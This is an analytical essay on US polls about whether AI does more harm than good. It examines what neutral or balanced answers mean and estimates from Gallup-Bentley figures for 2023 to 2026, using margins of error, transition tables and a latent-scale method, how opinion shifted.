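# When survey answers about AI move toward neutral: uncertainty, ambivalence or indifference

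## What a middle answer can mean

Many opinion polls on artificial intelligence (AI) offer a middle answer between the positive and negative ones, and the public sometimes seems to drift toward it. The American polling company Gallup, which asks about AI every year with Bentley University, found that fewer people in 2025 than in 2023 thought AI does more harm than good, and more chose "equal amounts of harm and good". The Bentley-Gallup (2025) report presents this result under the heading "Americans Largely Neutral on AI". A year earlier, Gallup's *Americans Express Real Concerns About Artificial Intelligence* described the same answer as a belief in a "net neutral effect". The drift then reversed, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026).

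It is hard to tell what people mean by a neutral answer. They may have weighed the matter carefully and landed in the centre, or they may never have thought about AI. Roser (2026) points out in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* that 37% of Americans chose the middle answer in a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey, so the group is too large to ignore.

### The states behind the answer

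Survey researchers commonly picture an attitude as a point on a line from very negative to very positive. As Sturgis, Roberts and Smith (2014) explain in *Middle alternatives revisited*, offering a middle option then means assuming that whoever picks it has a real opinion near the midpoint of the line. This is true of some people, but others pick the middle option in quite different states of mind. One way to see the difference is to imagine them all reading the same news story, say that a large insurance company has replaced 2,000 clerks with AI.

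A retired accountant has followed the subject for two years and concluded that AI will destroy about as many jobs as it creates. Her middle answer is a considered position. The clerks are one more example among the many she has weighed, so her answer probably won't change until much more evidence points the same way.

Ambivalence means that a person holds positive and negative views at once and that both matter to them. A nurse may be grateful for software that finds tumours early and also dread what AI will do to her son's chances of a job. A story about job losses may tip her into a negative answer, and one about a new drug could bring her back a week later. Priester and Petty (1996) illustrate ambivalence with Hamlet, who longs for death and also fears it. If he answered "neutral" on a single scale, his answer would not show the conflict. If good and bad feelings are each scored from 0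 to 4 and the bad score is subtracted from the good, the nurse gets 4 − 4 = 0, and someone with no feelings either way gets 0 − 0 = 0.

A neutral score with little feeling behind it often belongs to an indifferent person, who has considered the matter, or could, but doesn't care much either way. Suppose a fisherman knows what a chatbot is and doesn't mind whether chatbots succeed or fail. The story about the clerks won't matter much to him, and neither will most other stories, until one affects his own living.

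People who are uncertain don't know, or haven't worked out, where they stand. A shop manager has heard that AI will cure diseases and that it will wreck the economy, and he can't tell whom to believe. He would like something to settle the question, so the story may well move him to the negative side, and he may stay there. Other people have no opinion, which researchers also call a "nonattitude". A lorry driver has heard the letters "AI" on the radio and never wondered about them. The story could give him his first opinion or go unnoticed. Until he has an opinion, his answers may change from month to month for reasons unrelated to AI.

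Satisficing, as the psychologist Jon Krosnick uses the word, is giving an acceptable answer with little thought instead of working out the best one. A middle answer given this way may not reflect a neutral opinion. For example, a student who thinks AI does more harm than good might click the middle option on the fortieth question of a web survey just to finish. News about AI barely changes her view, but it may bring that view to mind faster, so that her next answer is negative.

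The definitions lead us to expect these reactions, but real people don't always fit a single category. A teacher who favours AI in laboratories and opposes it in her classroom is somewhere between ambivalence and a centre position. Kankaraš and Capecchi (2024) note in their research review, *Neither agree nor disagree*, that people tend to use the midpoint on personality questionnaires to mean "it depends".

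Respondents describe much of this variety. Kankaraš and Capecchi cite a study by Nadler and colleagues, which found that people most often interpreted a midpoint as "no opinion", "don't care", "unsure" or "neutral". *I have to pick a percentage now* (2024) draws on 20 cognitive interviews, in which people talk through how they arrive at an answer. The interviews come from the preparations for an American election survey in 2006. Researchers have described middle answers as a "dumping ground" for indifferent, unsure and ambivalent respondents, and the interviews support this description by showing that people match their reasoning to the category only loosely.

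A badly written question can also push people to the middle. Velez and Ashworth (2007), in *The Impact of Item Readability on the Endorsement of the Midpoint Response*, compared 115 questions from the staff surveys of a financial company based mainly in the United States. Employees tended to choose the midpoint more often when a question was harder to read. The correlation was a modest 0.25, where 1 would be a perfect match, so reading difficulty accounts for only about 6% of the differences between questions. On the average question, 19% of answers were at the midpoint, even though the employees were answering about their own jobs, on which nearly everyone has a view.

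Other evidence supports more trust in neutral answers. In experiments, Kankaraš and Capecchi gave British and American respondents twelve personality scales, with and without a neutral option. They concluded that most people used the option as intended and that a minority used it to avoid answering, especially on socially sensitive questions. But people know their own character far better than they know AI, so the result may not hold for questions about AI.

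### How the wording narrows the meaning

The wording of a middle option determines who can choose it truthfully. A satisficer, of course, may choose any of them.

| Kind of middle option | Example | Who can choose it truthfully |
|---|---|---|
| Neither/nor | "Neither agree nor disagree" that AI does more good than harm | People at the centre, and also ambivalent, uncertain and indifferent people and those with no opinion |
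| Balanced | AI does "equal amounts of harm and good" | Anyone who judges the two sides equal, whatever he or she feels about them |
| "About the same" or "about right" | AI is developing at a speed that is "about right" | People who hold that particular position |
| Unlabelled midpoint | The third of five points between "very bad" and "very good" | Unclear, because each respondent decides what the point means |
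| Separate "not sure", outside the scale | "Unsure" | Uncertain people and those with no opinion |

Of the middle answers, the neither/nor option has the loosest meaning. Sturgis, Roberts and Smith argue that someone with no view of the Prime Minister's performance can truthfully say he neither agrees nor disagrees that the Prime Minister is doing a good job. Someone who has watched closely and rates the performance as middling can truthfully say the same. On three little-known issues, most of the British respondents who gave this kind of answer said, when asked, that they had no opinion.

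A person who truthfully answers that AI does "equal amounts of harm and good" has made a judgement about its effects in the world, which is different from feeling neutral about it. Someone who expects AI to cure cancer and also to throw millions out of work can truthfully choose this answer, and so can someone who thinks AI makes little difference to anything. In Gallup's 2025 survey, 57% of adults chose the balanced answer, and 83% were somewhat or extremely concerned about the use of AI in hiring decisions. Even if everyone who didn't choose the balanced answer was concerned, at least 40 of the 57 in every hundred who did must have been concerned too, which is about 70% of the people under the heading "neutral". Concern about one use of AI is compatible with a balanced view of AI as a whole, but few would call it indifference.

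An answer such as "about right" is a position on the issue. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 8% too slowly and 27% "about right". The 27% expressed approval of the present pace. Gallup has offered a similar middle answer in a question about tasks, that AI does a job about as well as people do. Between 2023 and 2026 the share who thought AI drives a car worse than people fell by seven points, and the middle answer gained most of those points. This shift fairly plainly means that more people rate AI as equal to human drivers. People without an opinion may still choose such an answer because it seems safe, but they would not be answering truthfully.

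Respondents have to guess what an unlabelled midpoint means. Wetzelhütter (2020), in *Scale-sensitive response behavior!?*, randomly assigned 1,282 students at an Austrian university to four versions of a questionnaire on student participation, in which only the ends of the answer scales had verbal labels. Students whose scale had a midpoint but no "don't know" option chose the midpoint on an average of 7.09 of 20 questions, compared with 3.95 when "don't know" was offered beside the scale. This suggests that roughly four in ten of the midpoint answers given without that option stood in for "don't know". But when Sturgis and colleagues added "don't know" to the answer card in face-to-face interviews, the share of neither/nor answers did not fall. People may find it harder to admit ignorance to an interviewer than to tick "don't know" on a screen, though the two studies also differ in topic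 and scale.

The three answers to Gallup's AI question add up to 100% in the published results, so there is no separate figure for people who were unsure. On tariffs, in the same 2025 survey, Bentley-Gallup reported that 16% saw an equal mix of good and bad effects and 9% were unsure. Readers of the AI result can't tell those two groups apart.

### Who moved, and by how much

Most polls that track opinion are repeated cross-sections, in which the pollster asks a new sample the same question each time and compares the totals. Only panel data, which are answers from the same people at two or more times, show who changed their answer. Many pollsters also use "panel" to mean a standing pool of people they can question repeatedly. Four of the five American surveys that Roser compared, including Gallup's, drew their respondents from such a pool, recruited at random. Gallup's AI reports nevertheless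 compare yearly totals and do not track individuals. Bentley-Gallup's announcement of the 2023 results covers 5,458 adults, and the 2025 results cover 3,007.

Totals give only the net change. Suppose that of 100 people, 40 are negative about AI, 45 choose the middle and 15 are positive. A year later, the same people divide into 30, 55 and 15. The net change is ten people from negative to middle, and perhaps exactly ten people changed their answer. But the totals would be the same if 25 people left the negative answer (20 for the middle, 5 for positive), 15 left the middle (12 for negative, 3 for positive) and 8 left the positive answer (5 for the middle, 3 for negative). In that case 48 people switched. This gross change helps show what the middle means, because people with a settled view at the centre should mostly stay there from one year to the next, while people with no opinion should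 move in and out of it.

Some of the difference between any two polls also comes from chance in who gets sampled. The margin of error measures this chance variation. If a pollster drew many samples in the same way, about 95 in 100 would give a result within the margin of the figure for the whole population. Bentley-Gallup reports a margin of ±2.8 points for answers near 50% in 2025. A simple random sample of 3,007 adults would have a margin of about ±1.8 points. The published margin is wider because it accounts for features of the actual sample, such as giving some respondents more weight than others.

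A change between two polls carries the sampling error of both. For two independent samples with margins *a* and *b*, the margin of the change is √(*a*² + *b*²). When the margins are equal, this is about 1.4 times the margin of one poll. Bentley-Gallup's margin was ±1.8 points in 2023 and ±2.8 in 2025, so the change between those years has a margin of √(1.8² + 2.8²), or roughly ±3.3 points. Sampling error cannot reasonably explain a nine-point fall in "more harm than good", but it could explain a shift of a point or two. If some members of Gallup's pool answered in both years, the true margin is probably a little smaller, because a person's two answers tend to be similar. The margin covers only sampling error, not errors caused by a confusing question, which a larger sample would not reduce.

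A move from the negative answer to the middle one can have several explanations. Opinion may have grown warmer because people who once saw mostly harm now see some good as well, in which case their answers on related subjects, such as trust in the companies that use AI, should have softened too. People may instead have become less sure, which should raise the "not sure" share wherever pollsters offer that option. If more people have become ambivalent, questions that measure hope and fear separately should find both high, and if more have become indifferent, both should be low. Finally, opinion may have hardly moved while the measurement changed. Even if the wording stays the same from year to year, a longer questionnaire, a different sample or more hurried respondents could shift the answers.

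## Gallup's question on whether AI does more harm than good, 2023 to 2026

Gallup asks Americans about AI each spring in a survey on business and society that it runs with Bentley University. The published answers begin in May 2023. Gallup (2023) recruits respondents through random telephone numbers and postal addresses, and they answer online. Respondents complete the question "In your opinion, does artificial intelligence…?" by choosing whether AI does more harm than good, equal amounts of harm and good, or more good than harm.

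Gallup's wording leaves open whose harm or good counts, and whether respondents should judge AI as it is now or as it may become. One respondent may be thinking of her own job and another of the world in 2050.

| Survey | Adults | Margin near 50% (points) | More harm than good | Equal amounts | More good than harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 May 2023 | 5,458 | ±1.8 | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| 29 April–6 May 2024 | 5,835 | ±2.1 | 31% | 56% | 13% |
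| 5–12 May 2025 | 3,007 | ±2.8 | 31% | 57% | 12% |
| 4–11 May 2026 | 3,270 | about ±2.7 | 39% | 52% | 9% |

The margin for 2026 is an estimate, slightly smaller than the ±2.8 points that Gallup (2025) published because Gallup (2026) interviewed 263 more people. The next table shows each change in percentage points, with its margin in brackets, calculated using the formula for a difference between two polls. The margins for "more good" are narrower because sampling error is smaller for shares near 10%.

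| Period | More harm | Equal amounts | More good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2024 | −9 (±2.8) | +6 (±2.8) | +3 (±1.7) |
| 2024 to 2025 | 0 (±3.5) | +1 (±3.5) | −1 (±2.1) |
| 2025 to 2026 | +8 (±3.9) | −5 (±3.9) | −3 (±2.4) |
| 2023 to 2026 | −1 (±3.2) | +2 (±3.2) | −1 (±2.0) |

The entire fall in the negative answer came between the first and second surveys, and the following year brought no change that a survey of this size could detect. On this question, attitudes improved in only one of the "two years of improving attitudes" that Gallup described in 2026. By 2026 all three answers were within two points of their starting levels, and none of those differences exceeds its margin of error. Comparing only the first and last surveys would therefore miss the earlier improvement.

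Gallup's first reading, in May 2023, may have been unusually negative. ChatGPT was about half a year old, and Tech Brew's *Americans side-eye AI in new Gallup poll* presented the results as following months of worry that AI would doom humanity. If people were especially alarmed that spring, part of the later decline in negative answers was a return to normal. Gallup has no earlier reading to check this against. There is also no similar decline in Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026), where the share more concerned than excited stays between 50% and 52% from 2023 to 2026.

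### Names for the middle answer

Gallup and others have described the people who choose "equal amounts" in several ways. Marken and Nicola (2023), in *Three in Four Americans Believe AI Will Reduce Jobs*, counted them as favourable. They wrote that Black and Asian Americans had a more positive view of AI, based on the 67% of Black and 71% of Asian adults who chose either "more good" or "equal amounts", compared with 59% of White adults. Tech Brew described the same group as "split on the question". Gallup used the phrases "net neutral effect" in 2024 and "Americans Largely Neutral on AI" in 2025, when it also distinguished this group from people "whose opinions on AI are not neutral". In 2026 Gallup stopped using "neutral" for this question and wrote that many Americans recognise both the benefits and the risks.

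The middle answer can validly be counted with either the positive or the negative one. In 2023, 60% of Americans thought AI did at least as much good as harm, and 90% thought it did at least as much harm as good. In 2026, the figures were 61% and 91%.

"Net neutral effect" is a fair paraphrase of the answer, since equal harm and good cancel out. "Neutral on AI" is further from the wording because it describes a feeling. "Balanced" implies less and is accurate whether the respondent is calm, torn or bored.

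The word "neutral" better suits the middle answer to another question in Gallup's 2026 survey, which asked how people felt about businesses using AI to create advertisements. Bentley University's *Business in Society Report 2026* (2026) lists the options, which run from "very positive" to "very negative", with "Neither" in the middle. Gallup's *Americans Aren't Sold on Businesses Using AI in Advertising* (2026) reports 49% negative, 19% positive and 32% neutral. Someone who truthfully answers "neither" to a question about feelings doesn't lean in either direction, though they may also have no opinion at all. The 52% who chose "equal amounts" on the harm-or-good question in the same survey may include many people with strong feelings.

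Gallup reports no "don't know" share for this question in any year, so unsure people either picked one of the three answers or were left out of the percentages. If 9% of adults were unsure about AI in 2025, the same share Gallup found unsure about tariffs, and all of them chose the middle answer, they would make up about one in six of the 57% who chose it. Unsure people could make the middle group look larger than it is, but they could explain its six-point rise in a year only if their own share had grown by about as much.

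### Young adults and everyone else

Negative views of AI hardly declined among adults under 30 between 2023 and 2024. Gallup (2024) found that the share who saw more harm than good went from 30% to 27%, a difference well within the margin of error for a group that small. Over the same period, that share fell by at least seven points in every older group, and most among people aged 45 to 59, from 47% to 34%. Among adults under 30, it then rose to 36% in 2025 and, according to Gallup, to 47% in 2026.

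The national totals allow a rough estimate for adults aged 30 and over. Adults under 30 are about a fifth of American adults, so the national figure is about one fifth of their share plus four fifths of the share among older adults. For 2023 that means 40 = 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × *x*, which puts *x* at about 42%. The same calculation gives about 32% for 2024, 30% for 2025 and 37% for 2026. Adults under 30 therefore went from being roughly 12 points less negative than older adults in 2023 to ten points more negative in 2026.

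The national figure of 31% looked stable in 2025 because it averaged a nine-point rise in the negative share among the young with a fall of perhaps two points among everyone else. From 2023 to 2025, the negative share fell by about 13 points in the older group while it rose by six among the young.

The margins of error for a single age group are wide. If young adults made up a fifth of each sample, the margin for their result was about ±5 points in 2024 and ±6 in 2025, so the margin for the change between those years was about ±8. The nine-point rise only just exceeds that. The further 11-point rise in 2026 makes it much less likely that the first rise was due to sampling error, and the total rise of 17 points since 2023 is far larger than chance could plausibly explain.

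The group's membership also changes as people age, and about a quarter of those who were 18 to 29 in 2026 were too young to take part in 2023. If the other three quarters had stayed at 30%, nearly all of the newcomers would have had to choose "more harm" to bring the group to 47%. Most of the rise must therefore come from people who were already adults in 2023 and changed their minds.

It isn't obvious what troubled young adults about AI in 2025. They were the age group most likely to expect AI to create jobs (14%, against 6% to 9% of older groups), and Gallup found them the least worried about AI helping students with homework. From 2025 to 2026, the share of young adults who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75%, and the share who expected it to add jobs fell to 5%. Marco Marabelli, a computer scientist at Bentley, told Bentley University that students and young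 professionals worry about their future at work and about the electricity and water that data centres use. The Bentley-Gallup figures support the point about work but don't cover the environmental concerns.

In explaining the 2026 reversal, Gallup stressed people under 30, whose views did change fastest. But because they are a small part of the population, their 11-point rise accounted for only about two points of the eight-point national rise. The other six came from people aged 30 and over, who were also behind nearly all of the earlier fall.

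### Trust, jobs and knowledge

If people had stopped choosing the negative answer simply because they felt more positive about AI, answers to related questions in the same surveys should have become more positive too. Gallup has results for all four years on two such questions: how much people trust businesses to use AI responsibly, and how they expect AI to affect the number of American jobs over the next ten years.

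| Share of adults who | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| think AI does more harm than good | 40% | 31% | 31% | 39% |
| trust businesses "some" or "a lot" to use AI responsibly | 21% | 23% | 31% | 27% |
| expect AI to reduce the number of jobs | 75% | 75% | 73% | 79% |

The fall in "more harm" answers doesn't coincide well with changes in the other answers. Between 2023 and 2024, when "more harm" fell by nine points, expectations of job losses did not change and trust rose by only two points, which is within the margin of error. The next year, trust rose by eight points while "more harm" did not change. Concern about particular uses hardly changed that year. The share somewhat or extremely concerned about AI in hiring fell from 85% to 83%, and concern about AI driving vehicles and giving medical advice also fell by two points each.

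The share who trusted businesses "not at all" fell from 38% in 2023 to 33% in 2024, the one sign of warming in the first year, and then to 28% in 2025. Between 2023 and 2024, "not much" grew by three points, while "some" and "a lot" together grew by two. This resembles the move from "more harm" to "equal amounts", in which milder doubts also replaced the harshest judgements.

The 2024 results also imply that roughly seven in ten people in the middle group expected AI to reduce jobs. Gallup reported that 88% of those who saw more harm expected this, as did 59% of those who saw more good. Out of every 100 adults, that is about 27 of the 31 who saw more harm and about 8 of the 13 who saw more good. Since 75 in 100 adults expected job losses overall, the remaining 40 or so must have been among the 56 in the middle.

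By the same calculation, about a quarter of the middle group did not trust businesses at all, compared with 55% of those who saw more harm and 16% of those who saw more good.

These estimates are evidence against the idea that the middle consisted mostly of people with a negative view who were avoiding the question. If so, their distrust should have been close to 55%, and it was less than half that. The estimates are weaker evidence against indifference. A person can expect AI to eliminate jobs and not care, but it would be odd if most of such a large group felt that way. Both estimates fit a group of people who think AI's harms and benefits roughly offset each other. They also fit a mixture of quite different people, since the average of a mixture also lies between the extremes.

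In 2026, answers to the related questions moved together. The share of adults saying AI does more harm than good rose by eight points and the share expecting job losses rose by six, while trust fell by four, which is close to the smallest change such samples can detect. Only 6% of adults expected AI to increase the number of jobs, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. The evidence that Americans became more negative about AI in 2026 is therefore stronger than the evidence that they had become more positive in 2024.

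Uncertainty is harder to test, because Gallup's comparison of how knowledgeable people say they are about AI starts in 2024, after the main move to the middle. The share of adults who called themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable rose from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026, while the share choosing the middle answer fell from 56% to 52%. This would be expected if some people had chosen the middle because they lacked information and later made up their minds, but a simple change of opinion would look the same. Self-ratings also measure confidence as much as knowledge, and people who see AI in the news every day may feel informed without having learned much.

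In 2024, 9% of adults called themselves extremely knowledgeable about AI. Of these, 31% said it does more harm than good, 22% said more good than harm, and 47% gave the balanced answer, so people who feel ignorant aren't the only ones who choose it. Compared with the public as a whole, this group had the same negative share, a smaller middle and a larger positive share. If knowledge moved people out of the middle, in 2024 it seemed to move them toward the positive answer.

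Several people close to the survey drew hopeful conclusions from patterns like this. In the announcement of the 2024 results (Bentley University, 2024), Stephanie Marken of Gallup linked falling concern about AI's harm to growing familiarity. In Bentley University's *More Americans trust businesses to use AI* (2025), Mareike Möhlmann, who teaches information systems at Bentley, similarly attributed the rise in trust to people using AI more. Her colleague Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician, added that the technology had improved and that good uses were offsetting the early fears.

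The 2026 results suggest that familiarity with AI is not enough to make people view it more favorably. Gallup found that self-rated knowledge of AI had risen in every age group, and so had negative views of it. Using AI may still have eased some people's concerns in 2024, but if so, something else outweighed that effect in 2026.

### A middle answer that means "about as good"

Answers to another set of questions also shifted toward the middle, and that shift is much easier to interpret. In 2023 Gallup asked whether AI does each of nine tasks better than a human, the same or worse. 69% thought AI was worse at recommending whom a company should hire, 68% at driving a car and 62% at recommending medical advice. Respondents rated AI more favourably on tasks where mistakes matter less. MediaPost's *Consumers See AI Helping With Online Content, Shopping Advice* reports that 38% thought AI was better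 at customising what people see online, 30% the same and 32% worse.

By 2026, the share answering "worse" had fallen to about 61% for driving, and had dropped six points for financial advice and five for medical advice. All three declines exceed the margin of about ±3 points for a change between 2023 and 2026. Gallup reports that on each of these tasks the shift was mostly to "about as well", while "better" changed little. "Better" rose only for helping students with homework, from 26% to 29%, which is about as large a change as chance alone could produce.

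The middle answer here rates AI's ability and doesn't show whether the respondent is pleased. A taxi driver might decide that AI now drives as well as he does and be more frightened of it than before. The national results fit this. Between 2023 and 2026, Americans came to rate AI as more capable on several tasks, yet the share who saw more harm than good was the same at the end as at the start, and the share who expected job losses rose by four points. The higher ratings and the expectation of job losses may be connected, since a machine that matches people at a task is a more credible replacement for them, but Gallup has not published how the same respondents answered both questions.

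Some "about as well" answers are surely guesses, because few Americans have ridden in a driverless car and fewer have compared an AI's financial advice with an adviser's. But if guessing had become more common, the share choosing the middle answer should have risen on every task. On hiring recommendations, the task on which people rated AI lowest in 2023, the share who said "worse" barely changed.

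## What Gallup's percentages reveal about who moved

Between 2023 and 2025, the share of Gallup respondents with a negative view of AI fell from 40% to 31%, while the balanced share rose from 50% to 57% and the positive share from 10% to 12%. These totals don't show which people moved, but they limit the possibilities and, with a few assumptions, allow an estimate of how far opinion shifted.

### How many people changed their answer

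A group of 100 adults matching the totals in both years could have gone from 40 critics, 50 in the middle and 10 positive to 31, 57 and 12 in many ways. The table below shows three. In the "drift", nine critics move to the middle and two people in the middle move to the positive answer. In the "leap", seven critics move to the middle and two move directly to the positive answer. In the "churn", 20 critics move to the middle, while 11 people in the middle become critics and another two become positive.

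| 2023 answer → 2025 answer | Drift | Leap | Churn |
|---|---|---|---|
| More harm → more harm | 31 | 31 | 20 |
| More harm → equal amounts | 9 | 7 | 20 |
| More harm → more good | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Equal amounts → more harm | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Equal amounts → equal amounts | 48 | 50 | 37 |
| Equal amounts → more good | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| More good → more good | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **People who switched** | **11** | **9** | **33** |

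At least nine of the 100 people must have switched answers, because nine fewer gave the negative answer in 2025 than in 2023. At most 93 could have switched. Fifty people chose the middle in 2023 and 57 did in 2025, which adds up to 107, so at least seven must have chosen it both times, but everyone else could have changed their answer. Gallup's totals are consistent with any number of switchers from nine to 93.

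The tables matter for forecasting because each one implies its own rates of switching. In the churn, half of the critics leave within two years (20 of 40) and 22% of the middle group become critics (11 of 50). If the same rates held from 2025 to 2027, about 15.5 of the 31 critics would stay and 12.5 people from the middle would join them, which makes 28. The same calculation for every answer gives these forecasts:

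| | More harm | Equal amounts | More good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027, drift | 24% | 62% | 14% |
| 2027, leap | 24% | 62% | 14% |
| 2027, churn | 28% | 58% | 14% |

The drift and the leap give almost the same result for 2027 but differ after that. In the drift, every critic eventually passes through the middle and nobody turns back, so all 100 people end up positive. In the leap, the movement stops when no critics are left, with 81 people in the middle and 19 positive. Neither ending is credible, but the difference between them comes entirely from an assumption about two people in a hundred.

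If the churn is right, the middle had nearly stopped growing by 2025, because nearly as many people were leaving it as joining it. A reversal would also be much less surprising. In the drift and the leap, nobody moves from the middle to the negative answer, so negative answers can rise only if people start making that move. In the churn, a dozen people already make it, so a rise needs only a few more of them or fewer critics leaving the negative answer.

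Bentley-Gallup could narrow the range if some members of the polling pool answered in more than one year. Even a few hundred of them would be enough for a rough transition table.

### Opinion as a point on a line

A different calculation estimates how opinion as a whole shifted, not how individuals moved. It assumes that everyone has a position on the line from negative to positive, called a latent scale, and that these positions follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. People below a lower threshold say that AI does more harm than good, people above an upper threshold say that it does more good than harm, and everyone in between chooses the balanced answer.

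Put the zero of the line halfway between the thresholds, so that they lie at −*d* and +*d*. Let *m* be the average opinion, and measure both *m* and *d* in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread. (In a normal distribution, about two thirds of people lie within one standard deviation of the average.) Write Φ(*z*) for the share of people who lie below a point *z* standard deviations from the average. Then:

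- share answering "more harm" = Φ(−*d* − *m*)
- share answering "more good" = Φ(*m* − *d*)

Statistical tables also work backwards, from a share to its *z*. Call the two values *z*(harm) and *z*(good). They equal −*d* − *m* and *m* − *d*, and solving for the two unknowns gives:

- *m* = (*z*(good) − *z*(harm)) / 2
- *d* = −(*z*(good) + *z*(harm)) / 2

In 2023, 40% answered "more harm" and 10% answered "more good". In a normal distribution, 40% lies below −0.253 and 10% lies below −1.282, so *m* = (−1.282 + 0.253) / 2 = −0.51 and *d* = (1.282 + 0.253) / 2 = 0.77. The average American was about half a standard deviation on the negative side of the centre, but still inside the range where people choose the middle answer. The same calculation gives the figures for the other years, and the margins in brackets come from each poll's margin of error.

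| Year | *z*(harm) | *z*(good) | Average opinion, *m* | Half-width of the middle, *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | −0.253 | −1.282 | −0.51 (±0.04) | 0.77 (±0.03) |
| 2024 | −0.496 | −1.126 | −0.32 (±0.05) | 0.81 (±0.04) |
| 2025 | −0.496 | −1.175 | −0.34 (±0.07) | 0.84 (±0.05) |
| 2026 | −0.279 | −1.341 | −0.53 (±0.07) | 0.81 (±0.05) |

Between 2023 and 2025 the average rose by 0.17 (±0.08), so opinion became less negative by more than sampling error can easily explain. The middle also widened by 0.07 (±0.06), which only just exceeds the margin of error. Because Gallup publishes whole percentages, rounding could have raised or lowered that second figure by up to 0.03.

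If the average moves to its 2025 value and the thresholds stay where they were in 2023, the shares become 33% negative, 53% in the middle and 13% positive. The shift in average opinion therefore accounts for about three of the seven points by which the middle grew, and the wider gap between the thresholds accounts for the other four. Applying the two changes in the reverse order gives nearly the same split.

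With the 2023 thresholds, the middle's share could have been at most 56%, and only if average opinion sat exactly at the centre. The 2025 figure was 57%, with a margin of error of ±2.8 points, so this doesn't prove that the middle widened, but a warming of opinion alone would not easily produce the result.

*An Alternative to the Carlson-Parkin Method* (Henzel and Wollmershäuser, 2005) traces this method to a 1952 paper by Theil. Carlson and Parkin rediscovered and popularized it in 1975, when they used it to turn survey answers about rising and falling prices into an expected rate of inflation. Henzel and Wollmershäuser applied it to a survey in which the Ifo Institute in Munich asks roughly 1,100 experts in 90 countries whether inflation will be higher, about the same or lower in six months.

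In the formula's worked example, 10% of experts expect lower inflation, 50% about the same and 40% higher, which happens to be the mirror image of Gallup's 2023 result. With thresholds 0.2 percentage points either side of no change, the formula gives an expected rise of 0.13 points, two thirds of the way from the centre to the upper threshold. In Gallup's 2023 poll, average opinion is two thirds of the way to the lower threshold (0.51 out of 0.77).

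Carlson and Parkin could express their answer in points of inflation because they had official inflation figures. They assumed that people's expectations are right on average over the years, so they chose the width of the middle range that made average expected inflation match the official average. There is no official figure for how good or bad AI is, so the calculation for Gallup's question can give results only in standard deviations.

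### Where the method breaks down

The "wider middle" is hard to interpret because the calculation has no external scale. It measures everything in standard deviations, so *d* is the width of the middle divided by the spread of opinion. The same increase in *d* could come from people needing a stronger lean before they leave the balanced answer, or from opinions drawing closer together while the thresholds stay the same. On the second reading, the spread of American opinion shrank by about 8% between 2023 and 2025. More cautious answering and greater agreement would both give exactly 31/57/12.

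Estimates of average opinion have a similar problem. If both thresholds move down while nobody's opinion changes, the totals look as if opinion had moved up. If no opinions had changed, the lower threshold would have had to drop by 0.24 standard deviations and the upper one by 0.11 to produce the 2025 shares. This could happen if, for example, people who used to count a chatbot's silly mistakes as harm began to use the word only for lost jobs.

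Carlson and Parkin assumed that the thresholds lie at equal distances from the centre and never move. In July 2004 Henzel and Wollmershäuser tested this by asking the Ifo experts how large a change in inflation they would still describe as "about the same". The two distances were similar enough to support the assumption of symmetry, but they grew with the inflation rate that the experts perceived, which counts against fixed thresholds. Someone used to high inflation apparently still describes a larger change as "about the same". People used to a constant stream of AI news might likewise need a larger imbalance of harm over good before they call AI harmful, though nobody has shown this. A pollster could test it by describing invented technologies, each with stated harms and benefits, and asking the same question about each one every year. If the answers changed, the thresholds would have moved.

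The choice of a bell curve matters less. With a logistic distribution, a similar curve with fatter tails, the shift in average opinion explains about four of the seven points and the wider middle about three. Lolić and Sorić (2018) found something similar in *A critical re-examination of the Carlson–Parkin method*. They tried 2,688 versions of the method on euro area inflation, and changing the distribution improved the forecasts only slightly, while the method's other assumptions made more difference.

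A more basic objection comes from research on happiness, where surveys offer answers such as "very happy", "pretty happy" and "not too happy". In *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, Bond and Lang (2019) argue that researchers can almost never tell from such answers which of two groups is happier on average. The standard calculation requires happiness to have exactly the same spread in both groups. If the spreads differ, stretching one end of the underlying happiness scale can reverse the ranking, and the answers can't show which version of the scale is right. Bond and Lang checked nine prominent areas of happiness research and found that none met the conditions for ranking groups without such assumptions.

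Gallup's figures can be reversed in the same way. If the thresholds stayed fixed, opinion was more spread out in 2023 than in 2025, so the 2023 curve has slightly more people at its far positive end. If the scale is stretched so that each step upward (a step being the distance from the centre to a threshold) counts for more than about seven times as much as the one before, the few extreme enthusiasts of 2023 outweigh everyone else, and average opinion falls between 2023 and 2025.

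Few people would defend this way of measuring opinion, but the evidence for warming between 2023 and 2025 doesn't depend on it alone. Fewer people gave the most negative answer and more gave the most positive one, so any scores that rise from the most negative answer to the most positive give a higher average for 2025. The objection is stronger against claims about how views changed among people who gave the same answer both times. Some of the 31% who still saw more harm than good in 2025 may have gone from mild worry to dread, and their answers to Gallup's question would have been the same.

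The latent scale also fails if many people in the middle have no position on it. The bell curve still has to fit them in somewhere, so it makes the middle wider. Suppose everybody had a position in 2023, but by 2025 about nine in every hundred adults had none and chose the balanced answer anyway. With unchanged thresholds and an unchanged spread, that would account for the whole widening. Average opinion among the other 91 would be −0.35, almost the same as the earlier estimate. This problem would therefore have little effect on the estimated shift in opinion, but it would make the estimate of the wider middle unreliable.

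The totals count against one simple version of this story, in which critics and enthusiasts lost interest in AI at the same rate. If a fifth of each group had moved to the middle, the result would have been 32% negative, 60% neutral and 8% positive. The negative share fits, but the positive share rose to 12%, and that four-point gap is about twice the margin of error. Indifference or uncertainty could explain the growth of the middle only if it spread mainly among critics.

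A single line also can't show two feelings that change together. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed the same 114 people for over a year and scored their positive and negative attitudes to AI separately. The average positive score fell from 3.84 to 3.65 and the average negative score from 3.45 to 3.17. A single line would show only the difference between them, which rose from 0.39 to 0.48. That looks like a slight warming, although both feelings had weakened. The positive score also rose for 34% of participants even though the group's average fell. The group is far too small to represent the public, but Gallup's answers don't rule out a similar change in public attitudes.

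### Do people stay in the middle?

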